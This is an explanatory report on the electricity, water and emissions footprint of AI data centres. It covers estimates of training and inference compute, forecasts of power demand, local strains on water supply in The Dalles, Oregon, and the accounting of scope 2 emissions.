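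Most of the evidence on how computing divides between R&D and inference comes from financial figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about equally between the two in 2025, after a year in which R&D took more. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 60% for R&D and 40% for inference, based on press reports of $4.1 billion for R&D computing and a profit margin that implies $2.7 billion for inference. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The filing is the best of these sources, but it may date quickly, as Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure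 at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

A 2025 estimate by Epoch AI divides AI's power demand roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Training would then be about half of R&D, which is hard to reconcile with newer figures that put final training runs below a quarter, unless Epoch AI's "training" includes a lot besides final runs. The newer figures deserve more weight because they are based on company accounts.

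Shares of spending can differ from shares of electricity use, however. Under Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, which include the power that idle servers draw, a training server averages about 84% of its full power over a year and an inference server about 36%. A company that splits its servers equally between training and inference would then use 84 ÷ (84 + 36), or 70%, of its electricity for training. Research experiments may well leave more chips idle than a big training run does, so the share for R&D is probably somewhat lower.

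OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity in units of power over several years. According to Epoch AI, it had 0.6 GW at the start of 2025 and 1.9 GW at the end. If capacity averaged about 1.2 GW over the year and everything ran at full power, the company used about 10 TWh, roughly half of it for R&D. A single training run of 111 GWh would be about 2% of that half, or 4% if the actual power draw was half the capacity. This suggests that an individual training run, the subject of much of the public argument, uses a small part of a developer's energy.

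These proportions apply to a handful of companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and concludes that most of the world's total probably goes to firms outside the frontier. Nobody has comparable accounts for the other firms, where inference may take a much larger share.

### Why one site needs so much power

Training can take place far from a model's users because nobody is waiting for a response. Developers can therefore build wherever land and electricity are available, which is one reason large projects appear in rural places. But the chips must exchange results at the end of every round of training, thousands of times a day, and this is far easier within one campus than between cities. As a result, one point on the grid usually carries the whole load, including the rapid swings in power that the rounds cause.

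The size of the load depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. The 10²⁶ run would occupy 33,000 H100s and draw 46 MW if it lasted 100 days. Finished in 30 days, it would occupy 110,000 chips and draw 154 MW, for the same energy. A run five times larger would draw about 230 MW even over 100 days. Many runs already exceed that length, and Epoch AI expects durations to grow more slowly from now on because developers want to move on to the next model. It can then estimate the growth in power by dividing the growth in computing by the growth in efficiency and in duration. With middling values from its analysis,

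4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 times a year

Epoch AI estimates that the power drawn by the largest training runs is growing by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, which would take it from somewhat over 100 MW in 2025 to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030.

There are reasons to doubt the upper part of that range. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's own database up to August 2026, still puts the largest run at a little over 100 MW. That is about twenty times GPT-3's power draw in 2020, or growth of roughly 1.65 times a year. Developers have become more secretive since 2020, so the database may be missing the biggest recent runs. But Kaplan's statement suggests smaller runs, since a company that gets more from each operation can keep its runs smaller than outsiders expect.

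If training runs reach several gigawatts, a single site may not be enough. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW, and Ostrovsky notes that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and other developers could link theirs by fibre-optic cable. That would spread the load over several grids but would not reduce the total energy used.

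## Counts and forecasts of total electricity demand

Every national or world total for data centre electricity use is an estimate, because no meter records the combined use of all sites. Some analysts count the chips that manufacturers ship and work out how much power those chips draw. Others, including most utilities, count the sites that developers want to connect and judge how many will open. Much of the disagreement among forecasts for 2030 comes from the choice between these methods.

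### Counting chips

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab count chips. For each type of server they calculate

servers in use = servers in use a year earlier + servers shipped − servers retired

electricity = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

If a country receives 2 million AI servers a year and each runs for five years, 10 million are in use. At an average of 2 kW each, they draw 20 GW, and with a PUE of 1.145 the data centres use about 200 TWh a year. If the servers last only four years, 8 million are in use and the total falls to about 160 TWh. The full inventory also includes conventional servers, calculated the same way, and storage and network equipment.

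By this method, American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and would use 649 TWh, or 11.8%, in 2030. The published range of 521 to 843 TWh (9.5–15.3%) sets every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value at once, which Smith and colleagues think unlikely. With 15% fewer AI chips and nothing else changed, the 2030 total falls to 578 TWh. If the chips last four years instead of five, it falls to 590 TWh. Raising both the utilisation and the idle power of inference servers from 20% to 30% increases it to 782 TWh with the same number of servers. The largest of these uncertainties is therefore how companies run their inference servers. The laboratory's previous report, from December 2024, had assumed 40% utilisation for them.

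Shipment figures are also uncertain. The estimate for 2024 was at the low end of the earlier report's range, mainly because analysts had since lowered their count of the GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. Orders indicate future shipments only six months to two years ahead. The market research firm IDC, which supplies most of the laboratory's data, has cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its forecast of revenue, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger chips that each use more power. The method also assumes that every chip will have a building to house it and a power supply.

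The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. Use at sites built mainly for AI rose 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3% of world demand, with use at the AI sites tripling. That is average growth of 14% a year, slower than in 2025, and the IEA attributes its caution to equipment shortages. The research firm Gartner is less cautious about the near term and expects 26% growth in 2026, to 565 TWh, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

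The IEA and Berkeley Lab forecasts are hard to reconcile. Berkeley Lab's growth rate implies that US data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025, just under half of the IEA's world total. Its forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 would be more than two thirds of the IEA's world total for that year. In early 2025 the IEA used a broadly similar method but forecast about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments.

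### Counting projects

The research institute EPRI starts from a list of data centres that are operating, under construction or planned, and assumes that some fraction of each group will open. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the assumptions behind its three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
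| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The projections range from about 380 to 790 TWh. They are about 60% higher than EPRI's 2024 projections, mostly because developers announced many projects in the 18 months between.

*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports an even faster revision. In July 2026 the energy research firm BloombergNEF forecast 118 GW of American data centre capacity by 2030, 52% more than it had forecast seven months earlier, after the capacity of announced projects grew by 101 GW.

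An increase of that size shows that developers' ambitions grew, but not how much of it will turn into load. Companies that have never built a data centre are behind 52 of the 100 largest American projects. BloombergNEF also finds that the big cloud companies take 5.3 years to plan and build a site, and other developers 8.4 years. A project that entered planning in 2026 would therefore open in 2031 if a big cloud company built it and in 2034 if another developer did. Unless timelines shorten a lot, EPRI's high scenario, in which 30% of projects in early planning are running by 2030, looks optimistic.

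### Why figures for the same year differ

Estimates of how much electricity American data centres use today vary almost as much as the forecasts. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for 2025, over 50% more than the 234 TWh implied by Berkeley Lab's figures. Its 2030 forecast of 728 TWh is only 12% higher than Berkeley Lab's.

Such gaps arise partly because analysts count different things. Smith and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mining, which also uses buildings full of specialised chips. The US Department of Energy has estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity in 2024 (Lovins, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*). Adding it to the laboratory's 4.7% would give 5.3% to 7%. But Blanford, Wilson and colleagues say in *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's summary of its study, that their estimates include mining,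 and their 2024 figure is 177–192 TWh, no more than the laboratory's figure without mining. The two groups must therefore also disagree about ordinary data centres.

Terawatt-hours are a better basis for comparing forecasts than percentages of total demand, because a percentage also depends on how much electricity the forecaster expects everyone else to use. Smith and colleagues put 782 TWh in 2030 at 14.2% of the American total, while EPRI puts 790 TWh at 17%. The laboratory takes its total from a NERC forecast in which all other demand grows by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If other demand instead grew by 0.8% a year, the rate at which total American demand grew from 2019 to 2024, the laboratory's 649 TWh would be nearly 14% of the total rather than 11.8%.

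Data centres draw less power on average than their full capacity, though newspapers often call the capacity figure "demand". BloombergNEF's 118 GW would use 1,034 TWh a year if it ran without pause. But the firm expects data centres to take about 12% of American electricity in 2030, which is 560 to 660 TWh, depending on the national total used. The average draw would then be 64 to 75 GW, a little over half of the capacity.

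### Requests that never become load

A utility planning its own network has to know where load will appear, which a national count of chips doesn't show, so it relies on connection requests. The simplest forecast adds these up. But a developer may ask four utilities to connect one 500 MW campus and build wherever it gets the first answer, so the four forecasts together include 2,000 MW for that campus. If the finished campus uses half of its connection on average, as Smith and colleagues estimate for the country, its average load is 250 MW, an eighth of the forecast total.

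Such duplicate requests are common because each costs the developer little compared with the campus, and a place in several queues is valuable when grid connections are scarce. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told the trade publication Utility Dive that developers often "shop around" the same project. Other requests are speculative, made before the developer has a customer or financing.

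By February 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for 99 GW of new load, including 41 GW from data centres, according to Lovins. The state's record demand was 85.5 GW. State lawmakers told ERCOT to include utilities' estimates of large loads in its forecast, which produced a peak of 112 GW for the summer of 2026. In April 2026 ERCOT urged caution about its projections and cut the figure to between 90.5 and 98 GW, Utility Dive reported. PJM, which also uses its forecast to decide how much capacity to buy at auction, had lowered its expected demand growth through 2032 that January, partly because it had begun to vet data centre projects more strictly.

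NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) shows the same pattern across North America. Several regions lowered their summer forecasts because large loads were connecting more slowly than planned. In Texas, expected peak demand fell by 1.9 GW from the year before, largely because ERCOT had observed how big computing sites behave at peak times. Excluding demand that operators could switch off in an emergency, it fell by 3.7 GW.

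Despite these cuts, NERC's forecast of peak demand for the whole continent still rose by more than 11 GW, after a rise of 10 GW the year before, and 19 of its 23 areas expected growth. Its 2025 long-term assessment projected 224 GW of growth in summer peaks over ten years, 69% more than a year earlier, with data centres accounting for most of it, Utility Dive reports. A site that opens two years late lowers the forecast for this summer but leaves the one for 2035 unchanged. The record so far supports scepticism about opening dates and raw queues, but it is much weaker evidence about the eventual total.

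### Turbines, transformers and memory

The supply of necessary equipment provides another check on forecasts. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, the IEA reports, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. Supplies of transformers and of the electronics that convert power inside the racks are also strained. Chip makers are short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an accelerator's processor, and the IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

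Analysts disagree about whether chips or electricity will be the tighter limit. London Economics International, a consultancy, concluded that American projections for 2030 would need 90% of the world's chip supply, which it called "unrealistic". It wrote the report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has an interest in lower forecasts, but its objection is fair because utilities in different states may all be counting on the same chips. BloombergNEF reached nearly the opposite conclusion from expected chip sales. It calculates that, if nothing else limited construction, the chips would require 207 GW of new capacity in the United States by 2033, which is 63 GW more than it expects developers to build. BloombergNEF's forecast is more recent and uses a sales outlook that rose sharply with AI spending. But the 207 GW figure is an upper bound, and it is uncertain, like any chip forecast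 that runs far past the orders already placed.

Grid connections give a firmer test of the forecasts. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in one year. Smith and colleagues' central forecast requires connections to grow from about 44 GW in 2024 to about 148 GW by 2030, or 17.4 GW a year. Adding 10 GW every year would bring the total to only 104 GW. Gas plants on the sites themselves could supply more, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of them worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even if all 27 GW were built there, the total would be 131 GW, and data centres would have to use 57% of that capacity on average, against an estimated 50% today, to consume the forecast 649 TWh. That is possible, since operators are trying to use their connections more fully. But the central forecast seems to assume that construction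 will go well, and the upper end of the range, 843 TWh, seems unlikely by 2030.

### The forecast of 1999

Forecasters have been badly wrong about computing before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the Internet already used about 8% of American electricity, that computing as a whole used 13%, and that "half of the electric grid" could be powering the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the argument that followed.

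Researchers at Berkeley Lab checked the estimate by Huber and Mills, who had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 W. A computer and monitor of the time measured 135 W. At the article's figure of 12 hours online a week, that is 84 kWh a year, compared with about 1,000 in the article. Correcting such inputs cut Mills's estimate of the Internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. The researchers estimated that all office and network equipment, including telephone switching and the manufacture of the hardware, used about 3% of American electricity (Berkeley Lab, 2001). Huber and Mills's claim still spread widely. Lovins, who disputed it at the time, says it helped persuade investors to build hundreds of unneeded power plants.

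A decade later data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO, the association of state energy officials. Their share was still about 2% around 2017, when they used 60 to 80 TWh. Total American demand hardly grew in the 2010s either, as lighting and appliances became more efficient. Companies had moved their computing from underused servers in back rooms to large, well-run sites, which handled a huge increase in Internet traffic with little extra power.

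Sceptics of the current forecasts, including Lovins, expect efficiency gains to hold down demand again. They have a point about the risk of overbuilding, but the 1999 case was different. Huber and Mills were wrong about electricity use at the time, as measurements could have shown, and the laboratory that refuted their claim now publishes one of the higher forecasts. Current forecasts start from growth that has already happened. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centre use rose by 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, even as chips became more efficient.

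### A small world share and large local ones

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but they are concentrated in a few places. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. The 2024 total was about 7 TWh, which is roughly 0.02% of world electricity use but more than Ireland's urban homes used. The strain on Dublin's grid led the authorities to restrict new connections.

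The usual figure for Virginia is an industry estimate from EPRI, which puts data centres' share of the state's electricity demand at more than 25%, higher than in any other state. EPRI expects the share to rise by 2030, to 39–57% in one of its documents and 41–59% in another. In its medium scenario, seven more states pass 20%: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Developers went to northern Virginia for its network connections and tax breaks, and many now choose other states because they can get land and power there sooner.

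The effect on a grid depends on the local share as well as on how fast data centres grow:

growth in total demand ≈ data centres' share × their growth rate

For the world in 2025, this gives less than 2% × 17%, or about 0.3% a year, which power companies could meet with little advance notice. For the United States, it gives 4.7% × 22%, or 1% a year, which is more than the 0.8% a year by which total American demand grew from 2019 to 2024. If data centres in Virginia grew at the national rate, they alone would raise the state's electricity consumption by 5.5% a year, and planners would need to double the supply in about 13 years.

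## Estimates of water use and its effect on local supply

Electricity can cross several states to reach a data centre, but the water usually comes from the local public supply. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres could withdraw 80 to 150 billion US gallons of water in 2030 (300 to 570 billion litres) if they use as much per unit of computing as in 2024. That would be roughly 1% of what the country's public water systems withdraw, but the local share can be far larger. In The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,200 people, Google's data centres used nearly 40% of the city's water in 2025, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

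### Cooling towers and dry coolers

A site's water use depends largely on the equipment in the outdoor circuit, the last of the three circuits that carry heat out of the building. The comparison below combines Masanet's descriptions with the operating records and permits that Han and colleagues collected.

| Outdoor equipment | When it uses water | Electricity use | Water on the busiest day ÷ average day |
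|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Most of the year | Low | About 2 or more |
| Dry cooler with a spray for hot weather | Typically 5–15% of the year | Medium | 6 or more |
| Dry cooler alone | First filling and rare refills | High, especially on hot days | Does not apply |

A site described as "closed loop" can still evaporate water in an outdoor cooling tower, and some towers do so by spraying water over sealed pipes of coolant. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water circuit of a 100 MW site takes about 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, which is what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. Outdoor evaporation therefore matters much more to a town's supply than filling the circuit. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has closed-loop liquid cooling for its servers, but the company has still reserved 8 million gallons a day (MGD) for the hottest weather.

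Saving water can increase electricity use. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, but a dry cooler can only bring its liquid to within about 5°C of the air temperature. On hot days the chillers therefore have to do more of the cooling, at the hours when households also run their air conditioners. Han and colleagues compare two data centres that one company runs in Nevada. The one with mostly dry cooling had a yearly PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than the one that relied on evaporation. For new campuses in Louisiana, a large technology company claims that evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25–35% during summer peaks.

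Newer AI servers may weaken this trade-off. If the chips can accept coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler can supply it without a chiller whenever the air is below about 40°C, as it is for most hours in most climates. But fans still cool a fifth or more of the equipment in a typical liquid-cooled rack, and that part needs colder air.

### Water at power plants and chip factories

Analysts usually estimate a data centre's total water use with a formula that Masanet sets out:

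water = computing electricity × WUE + computing electricity × PUE × water per kWh generated

Data centres use water directly on site and indirectly through the power plants that generate their electricity. The indirect use is typically larger, but it rarely draws on the drinking-water supply, and the plants may be far from the data centre.

Withdrawal and consumption differ most at power plants, some of which pump river water past their condensers once and return it slightly warmer. Published estimates of withdrawal therefore range from zero to more than 200 litres per kWh, while estimates of consumption at the same kinds of plant stay below 5. If a study adds power plants' withdrawals to a data centre's consumption, its total can vary widely depending on which withdrawal estimate it uses.

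The formula also helps to show that dry cooling saves water overall, even though it increases evaporation at power plants. Suppose towers evaporate 1 litre for each kWh of computing, and a switch to dry cooling raises the PUE from 1.10 to 1.19. The site then needs another 0.09 kWh for each kWh of computing, about 8% more electricity. If power plants consume 1.11 litres per kWh generated, the extra electricity uses 0.1 litres, so the switch saves about 90% of the water. At 7.6 litres per kWh, the highest value in the US studies that Masanet reviewed, it still saves about 30%.

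Chip factories also use large amounts of water, but only five of the studies in Masanet's review quantify the water used in manufacturing. Han and colleagues cite an analysis in which the supply chain accounts for over 99% of one large technology company's water footprint. That figure covers the whole company, and the data behind such estimates are often incomplete.

### A 24-fold difference from the choice of inputs

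Masanet's October 2026 review covers 31 studies of data centre water use across whole regions or countries, nine in ten published since 2023. To show how much an analyst's choices matter, he took a low and a high published value for each input, then calculated American data centre water consumption in 2030 once with the low values and once with the high ones. The last column below shows the results of his formula when one input at a time is moved from its low value to its high one.

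| Input | Low | High | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 | 2.1 times |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 | 2.7 times |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | 1.6 times |
| Water consumed per kWh generated (litres) | 1.11 | 7.6 | 5.9 times |
| All four together | | | 24 times |

The totals are about 0.4 trillion and 9.7 trillion litres. Some of the gap reflects real uncertainty about how much computing there will be in 2030 and how it will be cooled. One WUE value is for buildings with advanced liquid cooling, and the other is for buildings that mostly use air-cooled racks and evaporation. The water consumed per kWh generated has the largest effect, and it depends much more than the other two factors on how the water is counted.

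Hydropower causes most of the difficulty in estimating the water used to generate electricity, because reservoirs lose water to evaporation and analysts must decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. They can count gross evaporation, which is everything that leaves the surface, or net evaporation, which subtracts what the land would have lost before the dam. They can then assign all of it to power generation or share it with irrigation, flood control and recreation. For American hydropower, gross evaporation assigned entirely to electricity gives 84 litres per kWh, while net evaporation shared equally among a reservoir's uses gives 4.32.

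Hydropower supplies about 6% of American electricity, so the first method of counting its evaporation adds 5 litres to the average kWh and the second adds about 0.3. That difference could explain most of the gap between the estimate of 7.6 litres per kWh and the estimate of 1.11, which leaves hydropower out. The higher estimate also relies on power plant data from 1995 to 2000. Of the studies that estimated indirect water use, 85% neither mentioned hydropower in their figures nor explained how they counted the evaporation.

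Masanet proposes 14 practices to make studies comparable, including stating which kind of water is counted, justifying each input, disclosing how reservoirs are treated, giving ranges, and publishing enough data for others to repeat the calculation. He scored the 31 studies himself, and they did worst on hydropower. They did almost as badly on matching inputs to the place and period, and more than three quarters used WUE or PUE values that did not clearly fit. About a third gave a single total without discussing uncertainty. Only one estimated how much capacity water systems would need on peak days, which can decide whether a town can serve a data centre.

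### The hottest day of the year

A town has to size its treatment works, pumps and mains for the busiest day, much as a grid operator plans for peak load. Engineers calculate the capacity a customer needs by multiplying average use by a peaking factor, the ratio of the busiest day to the average one:

capacity needed = average daily water × peaking factor

A site with cooling towers that uses an average of 0.5 million gallons of water per day (MGD) and has a peaking factor (peak use divided by average use) of 2.2 needs 1.1 MGD of capacity. If the owner replaced the towers with dry coolers that spray water only in hot weather, annual use might fall by two thirds. But the peaking factor could rise to 6.5, in which case the town would still have to reserve about 1.1 MGD and would need a pipe of the same size.

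An AI data centre planned in Wisconsin expects to use about 23,000 gallons on an average day but has requested 0.7 million gallons a day (MGD), more than 30 times as much, for a few hundred hours a year. Han and colleagues estimate that cooling 100 MW of computing by evaporation requires 0.5 to 2.5 MGD of capacity, and possibly over 5 MGD in a hot climate. In the last national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, American water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 MGD to spare. Han and colleagues argue that little has changed since, because towns usually expand capacity only in line with population. In Newton County, Georgia, one new data centre requested about 6 MGD, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

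Han and colleagues calculate that data centres built in the United States between 2024 and 2030 will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons per day (MGD) of new water capacity if water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 MGD. If water use per unit falls by 10% a year, the range is 227 to 604 MGD. At $10–40 million per MGD, based on 17 recent water projects, the new works would be worth $7–58 billion in the first case and $2–24 billion in the second. For comparison, the United States needs at least $1.3 trillion of drinking water and wastewater works over 20 years.

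These figures rely on company reports for average use, which is a strength because few operators publish anything else. The reports cover 86% of computing at the largest cloud companies but only 22% at firms that rent out space. The peaking factor of 4.5 is a judgement based on a handful of sites. Han and colleagues apply it in every scenario, even though they point out that sites which save water by spraying only on hot days have higher factors. If operators saved water this way, capacity needs would fall by less than the optimistic scenario assumes, but they would fall by more if operators moved to fully dry cooling. The total of 1,451 MGD is a sum of local reservations, and companies often reserve more than they use, so the country would not draw that much on any one day.

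The effect of data centres on water supply varies from town to town. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) compares the peak-day evaporation from ten American data centres with what the local utility could deliver. Evaporation ranged from 0.2% to 134% of that amount. Where water is short, the developer can pay for new waterworks, which may take years, or choose dry cooling, which uses more electricity from the grid. Tanks on the site can cover a few hot hours but not a heatwave that lasts for weeks.

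### The Dalles, Oregon

Google opened its first data centre in The Dalles in 2006. WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* reports that the city kept the company's water use secret for years and released the figures only after a 13-month legal fight with *The Oregonian*. The city has also supplied later figures, making this one of the best-documented cases.

| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Share of the city's water |
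|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2024 | 434 | About a third |
| 2025 | Nearly 550 | Nearly 40% |

The rest of the city used about 760 million gallons in 2012 and 830 million in 2025, so Google accounts for most of the growth. Google (2023) reported that it consumed almost 275 million gallons in 2021, compared with the city's figure of 355 million. Both can be right, because the city counts all the water it delivers to Google, while Google's figure excludes the water it returns as wastewater. Together, the figures imply that about 77% of the water evaporated, close to the 75% that Han and colleagues assume for the industry.

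Google used an average of 1.5 million gallons of water a day in 2025. In the part of the city that includes its newer buildings, measured use on the busiest day is 2.21 times the average, which would put Google's peak at around 3.3 million gallons a day. The city's treatment plant, built in 1950, has a peak-day output of 5.6 million gallons (Kurtz and Mitchell, 2024, *True Capacity*). Wells supply part of the city's demand, but Google alone could need more than half of what the plant can treat.

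Akinade and colleagues report a calculation in which a 250 MW data centre at The Dalles would take almost none of the water available in a drought, compared with 43% in Phoenix. The result for The Dalles almost certainly reflects the Columbia, one of the largest rivers in North America, which flows past the city. But the city takes about 80% of its water from the Dog River, a small mountain stream. Estimates based on river flow can therefore be low even where the local supply is tight.

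Under the City of The Dalles' *Infrastructure Agreement* (2021), a Google subsidiary agreed to build eight of nine water and sewer projects, worth about $28.5 million, and to give the city groundwater rights that came with a former aluminium smelter. The projects include wells and a system that stores treated water underground in winter for use in summer. In return, the city promised to provide an adequate water supply for the existing and new data centres as far as it reasonably could. Both sides agreed to keep the exhibit containing the expected volumes confidential. The city also agreed not to recover the capital cost of the projects Google built through Google's water rates.

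The water rights allow pumping at 6.01 cubic feet per second (3.88 MGD), or 1.4 billion gallons over a full year, but Google (2026) told an Oregon committee that it had transferred "over 100 million gallons" of annual rights. The figures may differ because water rights often have an annual limit below what continuous pumping would yield. If the smaller figure is close to the real limit, the transfer covers less than a fifth of what Google now uses.

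The Dalles plans $259 million of water projects over 20 years, and the monthly bill for a household that uses 8,000 gallons would rise from about $55 to $152 by 2044, according to *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (Columbia Community Connection, 2026). Payments linked to data centres should contribute about $3 million a year, or $60 million in total. But Google's property taxes on the data centres are 92% lower than the normal rate, according to Ehrlich's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2026).

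City officials argue that they would have to replace most of these works anyway. The treatment plant is about 75 years old and the main pipelines nearly 80, and together they account for $147 million of the plan. Critics reply that households are paying for industrial growth. The city expects commercial and industrial demand to rise from 2.6 to 5.7 MGD by 2044, while residential demand barely grows. The city needs a new plant because of the old one's age, so a fair division of the cost depends on how much of it pays for the extra capacity that industry needs.

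Columbia Community Connection expects Google to pay "more than $1 million" a year if its use reaches 1.4 billion gallons. That is at least $0.71 per thousand gallons, compared with about $6.90 for the household. Part of the difference is reasonable, because household bills include the cost of many small connections and Google built some of its own works. If Google's payment is close to that minimum, however, the household rate is about ten times as high, and a gap that large would need further explanation.

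The Dalles also wants part of a national forest so that it can enlarge its reservoir from 900 to 3,000 acre-feet. The mayor denies that this has anything to do with Google, and such plans date back to 1991. But *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) documents that the 2006 plan described a reservoir of 1,970 acre-feet, and that in 2020 the city told federal officials the existing one would be sufficient for at least ten more years. Google announced two more data centre buildings in 2021.

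### Places with more water to spare

Google reported consuming 1.3 billion gallons of water in 2025 at Council Bluffs, Iowa, more than at any of its other sites, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water*. If three quarters of the water it withdrew evaporated, it withdrew about 4.7 million gallons a day. The engineering firm HDR's *Council Bluffs Water Works Council Point Water Treatment Plant* page describes two municipal plants with a combined output of 25 million gallons a day. If all of Google's water came from them, it would use about 19% of that output on average. That is half its share in The Dalles, although the volume is three times as large. Its share on peak days would be higher, but Google has not published that figure.

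Data centres do not cause every water shortage near them. During a ban on watering lawns in central Iowa in June 2025, many people blamed Microsoft's five data centres in West Des Moines. These use up to 11.5 million gallons a month, or about 0.4 million gallons a day (MGD), while the ban cut the city's use by about 40% from 12.6 MGD, saving around 5 MGD. A local official told reporters that the region would have run short of treatment capacity even without the data centres (Axios, *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis*, 2025), and the figures support this. Still, the utility said in 2022 that it would consider further data centres only if they could significantly reduce peak use, and Microsoft changed the design of its sixth.

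In Hillsboro, an Oregon city larger than The Dalles, data centres used 111 million gallons of water in 2025, according to the City of Hillsboro (2026). That was 1.76% of Hillsboro's water demand and a fifth of Google's use in The Dalles.

### Farms and golf courses

Companies and their critics both compare data centres with other water users. Crop irrigation takes about 43% of the water withdrawn in the contiguous United States, while Han and colleagues project that data centres will take between 0.1% and 0.2% in 2030, excluding power plants. The comparison with farming is fair for questions about national water policy, or about a river basin where farmers and data centres compete for the same water.

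Comparing a data centre's water use with another use misleads when the two draw on different supplies. Golf courses get only about 10% or less of their water from drinking-water systems, so closing one may do little for a town whose treatment plant is at capacity. A hamburger's published water footprint consists mostly of rain that fell on feed crops, and less than 2% of it may come from public systems. Comparisons with homes also mislead, because an American home takes in about 138 gallons a day for indoor use but returns most of it through the sewer, while a cooling tower evaporates most of what it takes. Dividing a data centre's consumption by 138 gallons therefore gives far too few homes. Masanet found that 18 of the 31 studies made comparisons of this kind, and that only seven of those compared like with like.

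Google compared its 2021 water consumption in The Dalles to that of three large cherry farms, and to just over half of the groundwater the old smelter used at its peak. The farm comparison has some local relevance because farmers near the city pump from the same aquifer, although most of the city's water comes from the mountains. The smelter comparison is less reassuring, because Oregon declared the aquifer a critical groundwater area in 1959, the year after the smelter opened, and its level stabilised only after the smelter closed.

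## Accounts of greenhouse-gas emissions and air pollution

Power plants that burn coal or gas release carbon dioxide, which warms the climate by the same amount wherever it comes from. They also release nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which mostly harm people downwind. The big technology companies publish yearly totals for greenhouse gases but very little about local pollution, so outsiders have to estimate it from permits, court filings and models.

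### Two ways to count the same electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies use, sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns itself, scope 2 the electricity it buys, and scope 3 the rest of its supply chain, such as making chips and the steel and concrete for new buildings.

A company can calculate its scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the company's electricity use by the average emissions per kilowatt-hour of the grid it draws from. The market-based method instead uses the emissions of the power the company has bought under contract. The company proves these purchases with certificates. A wind or solar farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity.

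Take the site with 100 MW of computing described earlier, which uses about 1 TWh a year, and suppose its grid emits an average of 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh:

location-based emissions = 1 billion kWh × 0.4 kg = 400,000 tonnes

If a data centre's owner buys a million certificates from wind farms, one for each megawatt-hour the site uses, all the site's electricity counts as wind power and its market-based emissions are zero. The site draws the same power from the same grid with or without the certificates.

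The wind power should then disappear from everyone else's accounts. Suppose the grid supplies 1 TWh from wind and 9 TWh from plants that emit 4 million tonnes. Once the site has claimed the wind power, the other customers should report all 4 million tonnes, or 0.44 kg per kWh. If they use the grid average of 0.4 kg instead, they report only 3.6 million tonnes, and 0.4 million tonnes are missing from all market-based accounts. Accountants correct for this with a "residual mix", the average emissions of the power that nobody has claimed. But complete residual-mix figures exist only for Europe, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, so elsewhere two customers may count the same clean power.

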